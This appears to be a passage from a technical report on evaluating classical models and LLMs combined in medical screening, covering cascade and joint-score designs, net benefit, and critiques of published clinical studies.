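net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people screened. At t = 5%, the clinic accepts 19 false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm subtracts 1/19 of a true positive from the net benefit. At t = 2%, it accepts 49. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to how a wine importer converts costs in euros into dollars before subtracting them from sales. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 people screened with no false alarms.

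A clinic using net benefit has to state its own weighting, whereas F3's weighting is fixed by convention. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* argues that F scores can rank tests in an order that contradicts their clinical value, and recommends net benefit instead. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, include net benefit among the essential measures to report.

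The next table shows each design's net benefit in the example with independent errors, multiplied by 10,000 so that one unit equals one case found.

| Design | t = 2% | t = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everyone | 816 | 526 |
| LLM alone | 840 | 666 |
| Parallel | 852 | 620 |
| Series | 876 | 789 |
| Classical model alone | 888 | 743 |

The classical model alone does best when t is 2%, and the series design does best when t is 5%. Compared with the classical model alone, the series design misses 49 more cases but avoids 1,800 false alarms, or about 37 for each additional missed case, so it is better when t is above roughly 2.7%.

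The parallel design finds 19 more cases than the classical model but raises 2,700 more false alarms, or 142 for each additional case. It is worthwhile only if t is below 0.7%. With a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 207 false alarms per additional case.

Even the series design's advantage at 5% is doubtful, because the cascade was compared with a classical model whose threshold was set low, to suit a very cautious clinic. If the classical model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the sick and one for the healthy, its threshold could be raised until it found the same 931 cases as the cascade. It would then produce about 2,560 false alarms, slightly fewer than the cascade's 2,700, without any LLM calls. A fair test of a cascade should therefore include the classical model alone, with its threshold adjusted to the same recall.

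### Sending only uncertain patients to the LLM

In the series design, the LLM can clear a patient even when the classical model puts the probability of disease close to 1. A three-zone design prevents this. The clinic clears everyone whose classical score is below a lower threshold, flags everyone above an upper one, and uses the LLM only for the cases in between. Fanshawe and colleagues list this as the "believe the extreme" rule.

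To set the thresholds, the clinic can ask when the LLM's answer could change the decision. Two likelihood ratios describe how much each answer changes the odds of disease:

- After a yes: r₂/(1 − s₂) = 0.95/0.60 = 1.58
- After a no: (1 − r₂)/s₂ = 0.05/0.40 = 0.125

At t = 5%, a follow-up test is justified when the odds of disease are at least 1 to 19, or 0.053. A yes from the LLM multiplies the odds by 1.58, so it can raise a patient to that level only if their classical risk was at least 3.2% (odds of 0.053/1.58). A no multiplies the odds by 0.125, so it can bring a patient below that level only if their classical risk was less than 30% (odds of 0.053/0.125). The LLM should therefore be used for patients whose classical risk is between 3.2% and 30%. At t = 2%, the range is 1.3% to 14%.

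With bell-curve scores and independent errors, about 2,850 of the 10,000 people fall into the zone for t = 5%. This design finds 932 cases with 1,950 false alarms. The series design finds almost the same number of cases, but with 2,700 false alarms and nearly twice as many LLM calls.

The method requires calibrated risks from the classical model. The clinic should also measure the LLM's likelihood ratios on patients in the uncertain range, since those patients may be hard for the LLM too. If its recall among them were 80% instead of 95%, the zone for t = 5% would shrink to between 3.8% and 9.5%, because a "no" from the LLM would be much weaker evidence against disease.

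The lower threshold also limits recall, just as the first stage does in a series. In the example, the zone for t = 5% excludes 53 of the 1,000 sick people before the LLM stage. A clinic that requires 98% recall would have to set this threshold lower, regardless of the value calculated from t.

If the second test is scarce, the clinic has to decide which patients get it. *Optimal Allocation of Gold Standard Testing under Constrained Availability* (2020) examined this problem for HIV treatment. It assumed that laboratories could measure the amount of virus in the blood at only 15% of visits. The cheap first test was a count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and a low count suggests that treatment is failing.

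When avoiding false alarms mattered most, the virus test was best used to confirm failure in patients with CD4 counts between 17 and 201. As avoiding missed failures became more important, the best range to test shifted to patients who looked healthier, first to counts between 300 and 450 and finally to counts above 650. With that last range, the rule missed almost no failures, but its false-positive rate was about 80%.

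The best threshold for one test also depends on the threshold for the other, so the clinic should choose them together. Thompson gives an invented example of the parallel rule in which a patient takes the same test twice and the overall false-positive rate is 10%. Recall is 35% if both tests use the same threshold, and ranges from 30% to 39% for other pairs of thresholds with the same false-positive rate. The clinic needs labelled patients to search for the best pair.

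### Why a joint score is at least as accurate as a cascade

All these designs reduce at least one model's score to a yes or no at some point. A joint score keeps both. For a patient with classical score a and LLM score b, it starts from the likelihood ratio

LR(a, b) = P(a, b | sick) / P(a, b | healthy)

For a fixed number of false alarms, flagging patients in descending order of likelihood ratio finds as many cases as possible, because the pairs of scores with the highest ratios have the most sick people for every healthy person. Any other rule with the same number of false alarms swaps some of these pairs for others with a lower or equal ratio, so it cannot find more cases.

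By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most cases possible at any given false-alarm rate. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied the lemma to disease screening. They showed that the probability of disease given all the test results has the best possible ROC curve at every point, because by Bayes' rule it ranks patients in the same order as the likelihood ratio. A two-stage cascade is one rule for turning two scores into a decision, so at the same false-alarm rate it can catch as many cases as a threshold on the probability of disease given both scores, but not more.

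The argument also works for yes-or-no answers. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 3.10 when both models flag a patient, 0.24 when only the classical model does, 0.06 when only the LLM does and 0.005 when neither does. Flagging only the first group is the series rule, adding the second is the same as using the classical model alone, and adding the third gives the parallel rule. Using the LLM alone is not among these rules because it would flag the third group but clear the second, which has a higher likelihood ratio. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* presents an algorithm that finds the best rules in this way for any number of independent tests.

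For the next table, the LLM's scores also follow two bell curves of equal width, and the errors are independent. Each design uses its best thresholds for the given t. The figures are net benefit in cases per 10,000 people, except in the last column, which shows the number of LLM calls.

| Design | t = 2% | t = 5% | LLM calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model alone | 891 | 798 | 0 |
| Three zones | 908 | 829 | 3,750 at 2%, 2,850 at 5% |
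| Joint score | 920 | 856 | 10,000 |

The three-zone design achieves more than half of the joint score's improvement over the classical model. If the LLM could answer only yes or no, the two designs would make identical decisions, because neither answer would change the decision outside the middle zone. The rest of the joint score's improvement comes from using the LLM's graded scores.

The clinic has to estimate the joint score from labelled patients, for instance by fitting a logistic regression to the two models' scores, and a bad fit can remove the advantage. In *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005) combined pairs of blood proteins from 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without. For some pairs, the logistic regression combination separated the groups less well than one protein alone. Choosing the weights to maximise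 the AUROC avoided this problem in their examples.

### What can justify a cascade

A good joint score is at least as accurate as a cascade, so the obvious reason to use a cascade is that it makes fewer LLM calls. Vickers and colleagues describe how to include the burden of a test in net benefit. The clinic decides how many people it would test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracts one case from the net benefit each time that many people are tested. In a cascade, only patients who reach the LLM are counted as tested.

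In the example at t = 5%, the joint score leads the three-zone design by 27 cases per 10,000 people but needs about 7,150 more calls, or about 265 for each additional case. With GPT-6 Sol and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a call costs about one cent, so the three-zone design would be the better choice only if the clinic were unwilling to spend $2.80 to find one more case.

Running Sol on all 10,000 people would cost about $105, compared with $58 for the series design and $30 for the three-zone design. Varadharajulu's thesis assumes that a single false alarm costs $100, so for short table rows, saving LLM calls is a weak reason to accept a less accurate design. The reason is stronger if each call requires ten votes or a long medical record, or if staff must review every answer.

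A cascade makes more sense when the LLM has information that the classical model lacks. If both models get the same row, the LLM can add only what the classical model failed to learn from its training patients. With enough training data and a suitable classical model, that could be nothing, because the classical model would already use all the predictive information in the row. Doctors' notes may contain symptoms or family history that no column records. Collecting and preparing those notes for everyone may be expensive, so a clinic could reasonably do it only for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain from the table alone.

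## What tests of combined and staged systems have found

Combining an LLM with a classical model, whether by a vote, a cascade or another method, can improve on the classical model only if the LLM's answer contains information about the patient that the classical score leaves out. Researchers have tested several combined systems on patient data. Most did not measure this extra information directly, but the published figures often show how much there could have been.

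### How to measure what the LLM adds

A direct test needs labelled patients whom neither model has seen. Researchers fit a logistic regression to the two scores:

log-odds of disease = a + b × (classical log-odds) + c × (LLM log-odds)

If c is close to zero, the LLM's score is of no use to someone who already has the classical score. If c is clearly positive, they can compare the combined score's AUROC or net benefit with the classical model's in another group of patients.

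A clinic that worries about missed cases can also count how many of the classical model's misses the LLM catches, but it needs to count how many healthy people the LLM flags too. Suppose the classical model clears 1,000 people, 20 of whom are sick, and the LLM flags 10 of those 20. If the LLM also flags 490 of the 980 healthy people, it does no better than picking people at random. If it flags only 98 of the healthy people, a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being sick, compared with 2% for the whole group.

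The share of missed cases that the LLM catches is hard to measure because a good first model misses few cases. A model with 95% recall misses 20 of every 400 cases. If the LLM catches 10 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 27% to 73%.

A combined system also needs to be compared with a combination of two classical models. Averaging the predictions of different models often improves accuracy even when they all use the same data, and a hospital could get that gain without an LLM.

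### When the LLM reads the same table

Amin, Ahmmod and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning Ensembles and Large Language Models for Heart Disease Prediction*, used the combined heart data with 1,190 records. They trained five tree models on 60% of the records and combined their predictions by voting, which was 95.78% accurate. The best vote among LLMs was 78.9% accurate. In the final system, Gemini 2.5 Flash combined the tree models' probabilities with a few-shot prediction from GPT-4.1, and the resulting predictions were 96.62% accurate.

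Both of the higher figures are consistent with a test group of 237 people, in which the trees classified 227 correctly and the combined system 229. Even if the LLMs corrected two of the trees' errors and introduced none, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5. Most of the combined system's gain over the best single model, CatBoost at 92.44%, comes from letting the trees vote rather than from adding the LLMs.

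Amin and colleagues don't mention removing the 272 duplicates. If the duplicates were kept and 60% of the records were used for training, about 27% of the test records would also appear in the training set, leaving the LLMs fewer errors to correct. A test on data without duplicates might show a larger gain or no gain.

Tian, Kitessa and colleagues (2026) connected the two kinds of model more closely in *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)*, predicting whether 2,192 patients with multiple sclerosis would relapse within three years of their first clinic visit. Their language model was ClinicalBERT, a small model pretrained on hospital notes. They trained part of it further on the patients' labels, so the study did not test a prompted LLM.

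ClinicalBERT converted each patient's row, written as text, into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to five. They then trained a random forest on the original features plus these five numbers. In the next round, they trained ClinicalBERT to match both the true labels and the forest's probabilities, and the cycle started again.

The forest's AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.721, but the higher figure is the best of 16 rounds on the test patients, so luck probably contributed to it. The 16 scores averaged 0.709 and all were higher than the original forest's, so luck does not explain the whole gain. The practical benefit was small. With both forests set to find about 80% of relapses, specificity rose from 44.5% to 47.3%, or about eight fewer false alarms among some 280 people who did not relapse.

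The text contained only information from the table, so the gain must come from ClinicalBERT's pretraining or from having a second kind of model. Tian and colleagues did not test an ordinary neural network in ClinicalBERT's place, which would have distinguished these explanations. On a diabetes table with 70,692 rows, the same method raised the forest's AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.829. This fits the expectation that a second model using the same data adds little once the classical model has enough patients to learn from.

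### When the LLM also reads reports and notes

The lymph node study, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, gave its LLMs somewhat more information. It covered 767 people with lung cancer at a Beijing hospital, 104 of whom had cancer in certain lymph nodes in the chest. The classical models used 26 features, some extracted from scan reports. The LLMs received patient data that included the scan reports and medical history as free text.

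The researchers prompted the LLM to estimate the risk from the patient's data alone, then revise the estimate using the classical model's probability and the share of patients with affected nodes. They ran each prompt five times and combined the answers.

| System | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano alone | 0.749 | 0.335 |
| Random forest alone | 0.752 | 0.402 |
| Four trained models combined | 0.767 | 0.386 |
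| GPT-5.4-nano with the forest's prediction | 0.781 | 0.415 |

The 0.781 in the last row is probably too high, because it comes from one of the best of 48 combinations of LLM, trained model and averaging method. The general pattern is better evidence. 47 of the 48 combinations had a higher AUROC than the trained model they started from, although these results are not independent because they all use the same patients. Average precision did not clearly improve for the forest (p = 0.53), and it fell when DeepSeek-V3.2 revised the forest's predictions.

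The third row shows that about half of the forest's gain in AUROC could come from combining models of any kind. The study also lacks the simplest comparison, an average of the forest's probability and the LLM's own estimate. If that average did as well, showing the LLM the forest's prediction would be unnecessary.

The study closest to a direct test of a cascade concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, worked with two emergency departments in San Diego. The first stage of their system was COMPOSER, a neural network that calculates an hourly risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Scores above 0.75 triggered an alarm and those below 0.5 did not. For scores in between, the LLM Mixtral 8x7B searched the doctors'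 notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it.

A formula combined the signs the LLM found and ranked the 19 conditions by likelihood, so the LLM did not make the diagnosis itself. The system raised an alarm if severe sepsis was among the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. The researchers had tuned the formula on earlier patients, so the second stage also depended on labelled data.

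Researchers tested the system on past patients and then on 754 new emergency visits, 139 of them with sepsis. During the second test, the system ran without showing its alarms to staff.

| System | Past patients: recall | Past patients: precision | New patients: recall | New patients: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.6 | 72.9% | 22.6% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| With LLM, sepsis likelihood only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
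| With LLM, ranking of 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| With LLM, asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | – | – |

Recall was almost the same with and without the ranking system, so the false alarm counts can be compared fairly. Among the new patients, false alarms fell from roughly 290 to 70. Asking Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse and missed more than half of the cases.

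Precision was probably lower than reported, however. In use, the system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is anywhere in the top five, but in the evaluation, a patient without sepsis counted as a false alarm only if severe sepsis ranked first. This rule doesn't affect the version that calculates only the likelihood of sepsis, because that version produces no ranking. Its smaller improvement, from 22.6% to 31.9%, may therefore be closer to the true benefit.

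Some of the information in the notes was the doctors' own suspicion. When Shashikumar and colleagues looked only at patients for whom doctors had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, COMPOSER alone had a precision of 55.4%, about the same as the full cascade had on all patients. A hospital could check for those orders without an LLM. The cascade's precision in this group was higher, at 80.1%, so the notes seem to have contained information that the orders did not, although the lenient counting applies here too.

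The study also can't show how many sepsis cases the whole system would miss. It included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so it left out any sepsis patients the first stage missed. If a tenth of all sepsis patients never exceeded 0.5, for example, overall recall would be 65% instead of 72%. None of the tests described here measured the recall of a classical-to-LLM cascade on a full screening population.

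### Deferring the difficult cases

A cascade with fixed thresholds sends uncertain cases to the LLM, assuming the LLM will do better on them. A deferral model tries to learn from data which cases to send. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) tested a deferral model on medical text. In the first task, BioBERT, a small language model trained on labelled examples, classified sentences by whether they described a harmful drug reaction. A logistic regression then estimated how likely BioBERT was to be wrong about each sentence, using BioBERT's confidence and features of the sentence, such as its length and whether it contained the words "caused by". Sentences with a high estimate went to GPT-5-nano.

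| Method, tested on 500 sentences | Share sent to the LLM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 0.765 |
| BioBERT alone | 0% | 0.911 |
| Random deferral | 7% | 0.903 |
| Learned deferral | 7% | 0.928 |

GPT-5-nano was much less accurate than BioBERT overall but still improved the result, because it found 95% of the drug reactions and BioBERT found only 88%. (The paper gives GPT-5-nano's precision as 78%, but its F1 and recall imply about 64%.) The improvement was about five fewer errors in 500 sentences. A simple rule that deferred whenever BioBERT's confidence was below 0.95 achieved an F1 of 0.921, so learning when to defer added very little.

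In the second task, on treatment outcomes, deferral raised F1 from 0.887 to 0.980. But GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 labelled the cases, and the researchers kept only those where the two models agreed. This method favours any system that includes another LLM.

Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, reversed the order and put the LLM first. They studied 955 lung nodules, which are small growths. The LLM read a description of each nodule's size, position, shape and edges and gave its confidence that the nodule was malignant, which the researchers recalibrated with Platt scaling. The LLM classified the nodule if the recalibrated confidence was at least 78% or at most 22%, and a neural network trained on the scans classified the rest.

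The LLM made the final classification for 76.5% of the nodules. The combined system classified 86.9% of nodules correctly, compared with 85.1% for the network alone, a difference of about 17 nodules. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.920 against 0.933, so adding the LLM did not improve the ranking.

Here the LLM did have information that the network lacked, but it came from radiologists who had already rated the nodule's features on each scan. The label was also based on radiologists' ratings of how malignant the nodule looked, not on a biopsy result. The descriptions could therefore help the LLM predict the radiologists' opinion without helping it find more cancers. Islam and colleagues present their system as a way to reduce the need for models trained on images, but a hospital using it would still need a radiologist to describe every nodule.

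### Two other kinds of screening

Researchers who write reviews face a problem similar to a screening clinic's. They search databases, read the titles and abstracts of thousands of studies, and keep the promising ones for a full reading. If they wrongly exclude a study at this stage, they usually don't find it again later.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) measured recall and workload on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. An experienced reviewer, a team of four assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 42% to 45% of the records and found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies known to be eligible. Gemini 3.1 found 83.9% of these studies but kept 56.7% of the records.

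The two GPT-5.4 runs, which used the same prompt and settings, disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Applying the parallel rule to the two runs would have found about 87% of the eligible studies while keeping 46% to 49% of the records. That recall is higher than either Gemini or a single GPT-5.4 run achieved, with a modest amount of extra reading.

Running an LLM twice may not recover as many missed patients. An abstract usually contains most of the information needed to judge it, so a second run can correct a misreading, but a patient's row may show no sign of the disease. The recall figures also have a familiar weakness, because nobody checked the full text of the 209 records that the reviewers had not put forward. Figalová and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend human supervision instead of letting an LLM exclude records alone.

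Diabetes screening better illustrates what a second stage should do. Many programmes begin with a short questionnaire about risk factors such as age, weight and family history. People with a high score then have a blood test that measures glucose or HbA1c, a marker of average glucose over the past few months. In this series design, the blood test can remove most of the false alarms because doctors define diabetes by these measurements.

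An LLM that rereads the questionnaire answers has no new measurement, so it can't replace the blood test. At most, it could help choose who gets one. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a fine-tuned LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, estimates every eligible patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. A clinician then selects patients for a detailed report. Because the LLM is the first stage, its mistakes limit the recall of every later stage.

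### Using an LLM without letting it predict

An LLM can also prepare the data and leave the prediction to a classical model. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built such a system, ClaMPAPP, for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama-3.1-8B reads a note and fills in a table with features such as temperature and white blood cell count. A program deletes impossible values, and XGBoost calculates the risk. The researchers trained XGBoost on data from 580 children in Regensburg and tested the system on 202 others there and 301 in Düsseldorf.

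| System | Regensburg: missed (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

In Regensburg, ClaMPAPP missed fewer cases of appendicitis and raised fewer false alarms than o3-pro and GPT-5.5. In Düsseldorf, it missed far fewer cases than they did but raised false alarms for most of the children without appendicitis, so the systems were operating at different trade-offs between the two errors. ClaMPAPP's AUROC there was 0.804, which means it would find about 55% of cases at GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate if its scores for children with and without appendicitis follow bell curves of equal width. GPT-5.5 found 66%. ClaMPAPP's advantage may therefore have disappeared at the new hospital,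 and it may have missed few cases there only because its threshold was lower.

The researchers had generated the notes from the patient tables, using the same LLM that later extracted the features, so the text contained no additional information and was probably easier to read than a real doctor's note. XGBoost had only 20 false alarms in Regensburg when it used the table directly, so converting the table to text and back seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. In the Düsseldorf results, ClaMPAPP's four counts are identical to those reported for another model, LightGBM, and differ from those for XGBoost, so it is unclear which model produced them.

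An LLM can also write the program that trains the classical model. A coding agent, which is an LLM that can run and correct its own code, can clean a table, compare several models and adjust the threshold. The hospital then has an ordinary classical model and needs no LLM calls for its patients. In ForestLLM, a related example from 2026 by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o designed a small random forest.

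An agent can also make common mistakes, such as choosing a model by its test results, faster than a person can. It may use features that doctors would not have in practice. The appendicitis data, for instance, include each child's length of stay in hospital, which Bateni and Abdolali list among the features their system extracts. Children who have surgery tend to stay longer, so length of stay may well help to predict appendicitis, but doctors do not yet know it when they decide whether to operate.
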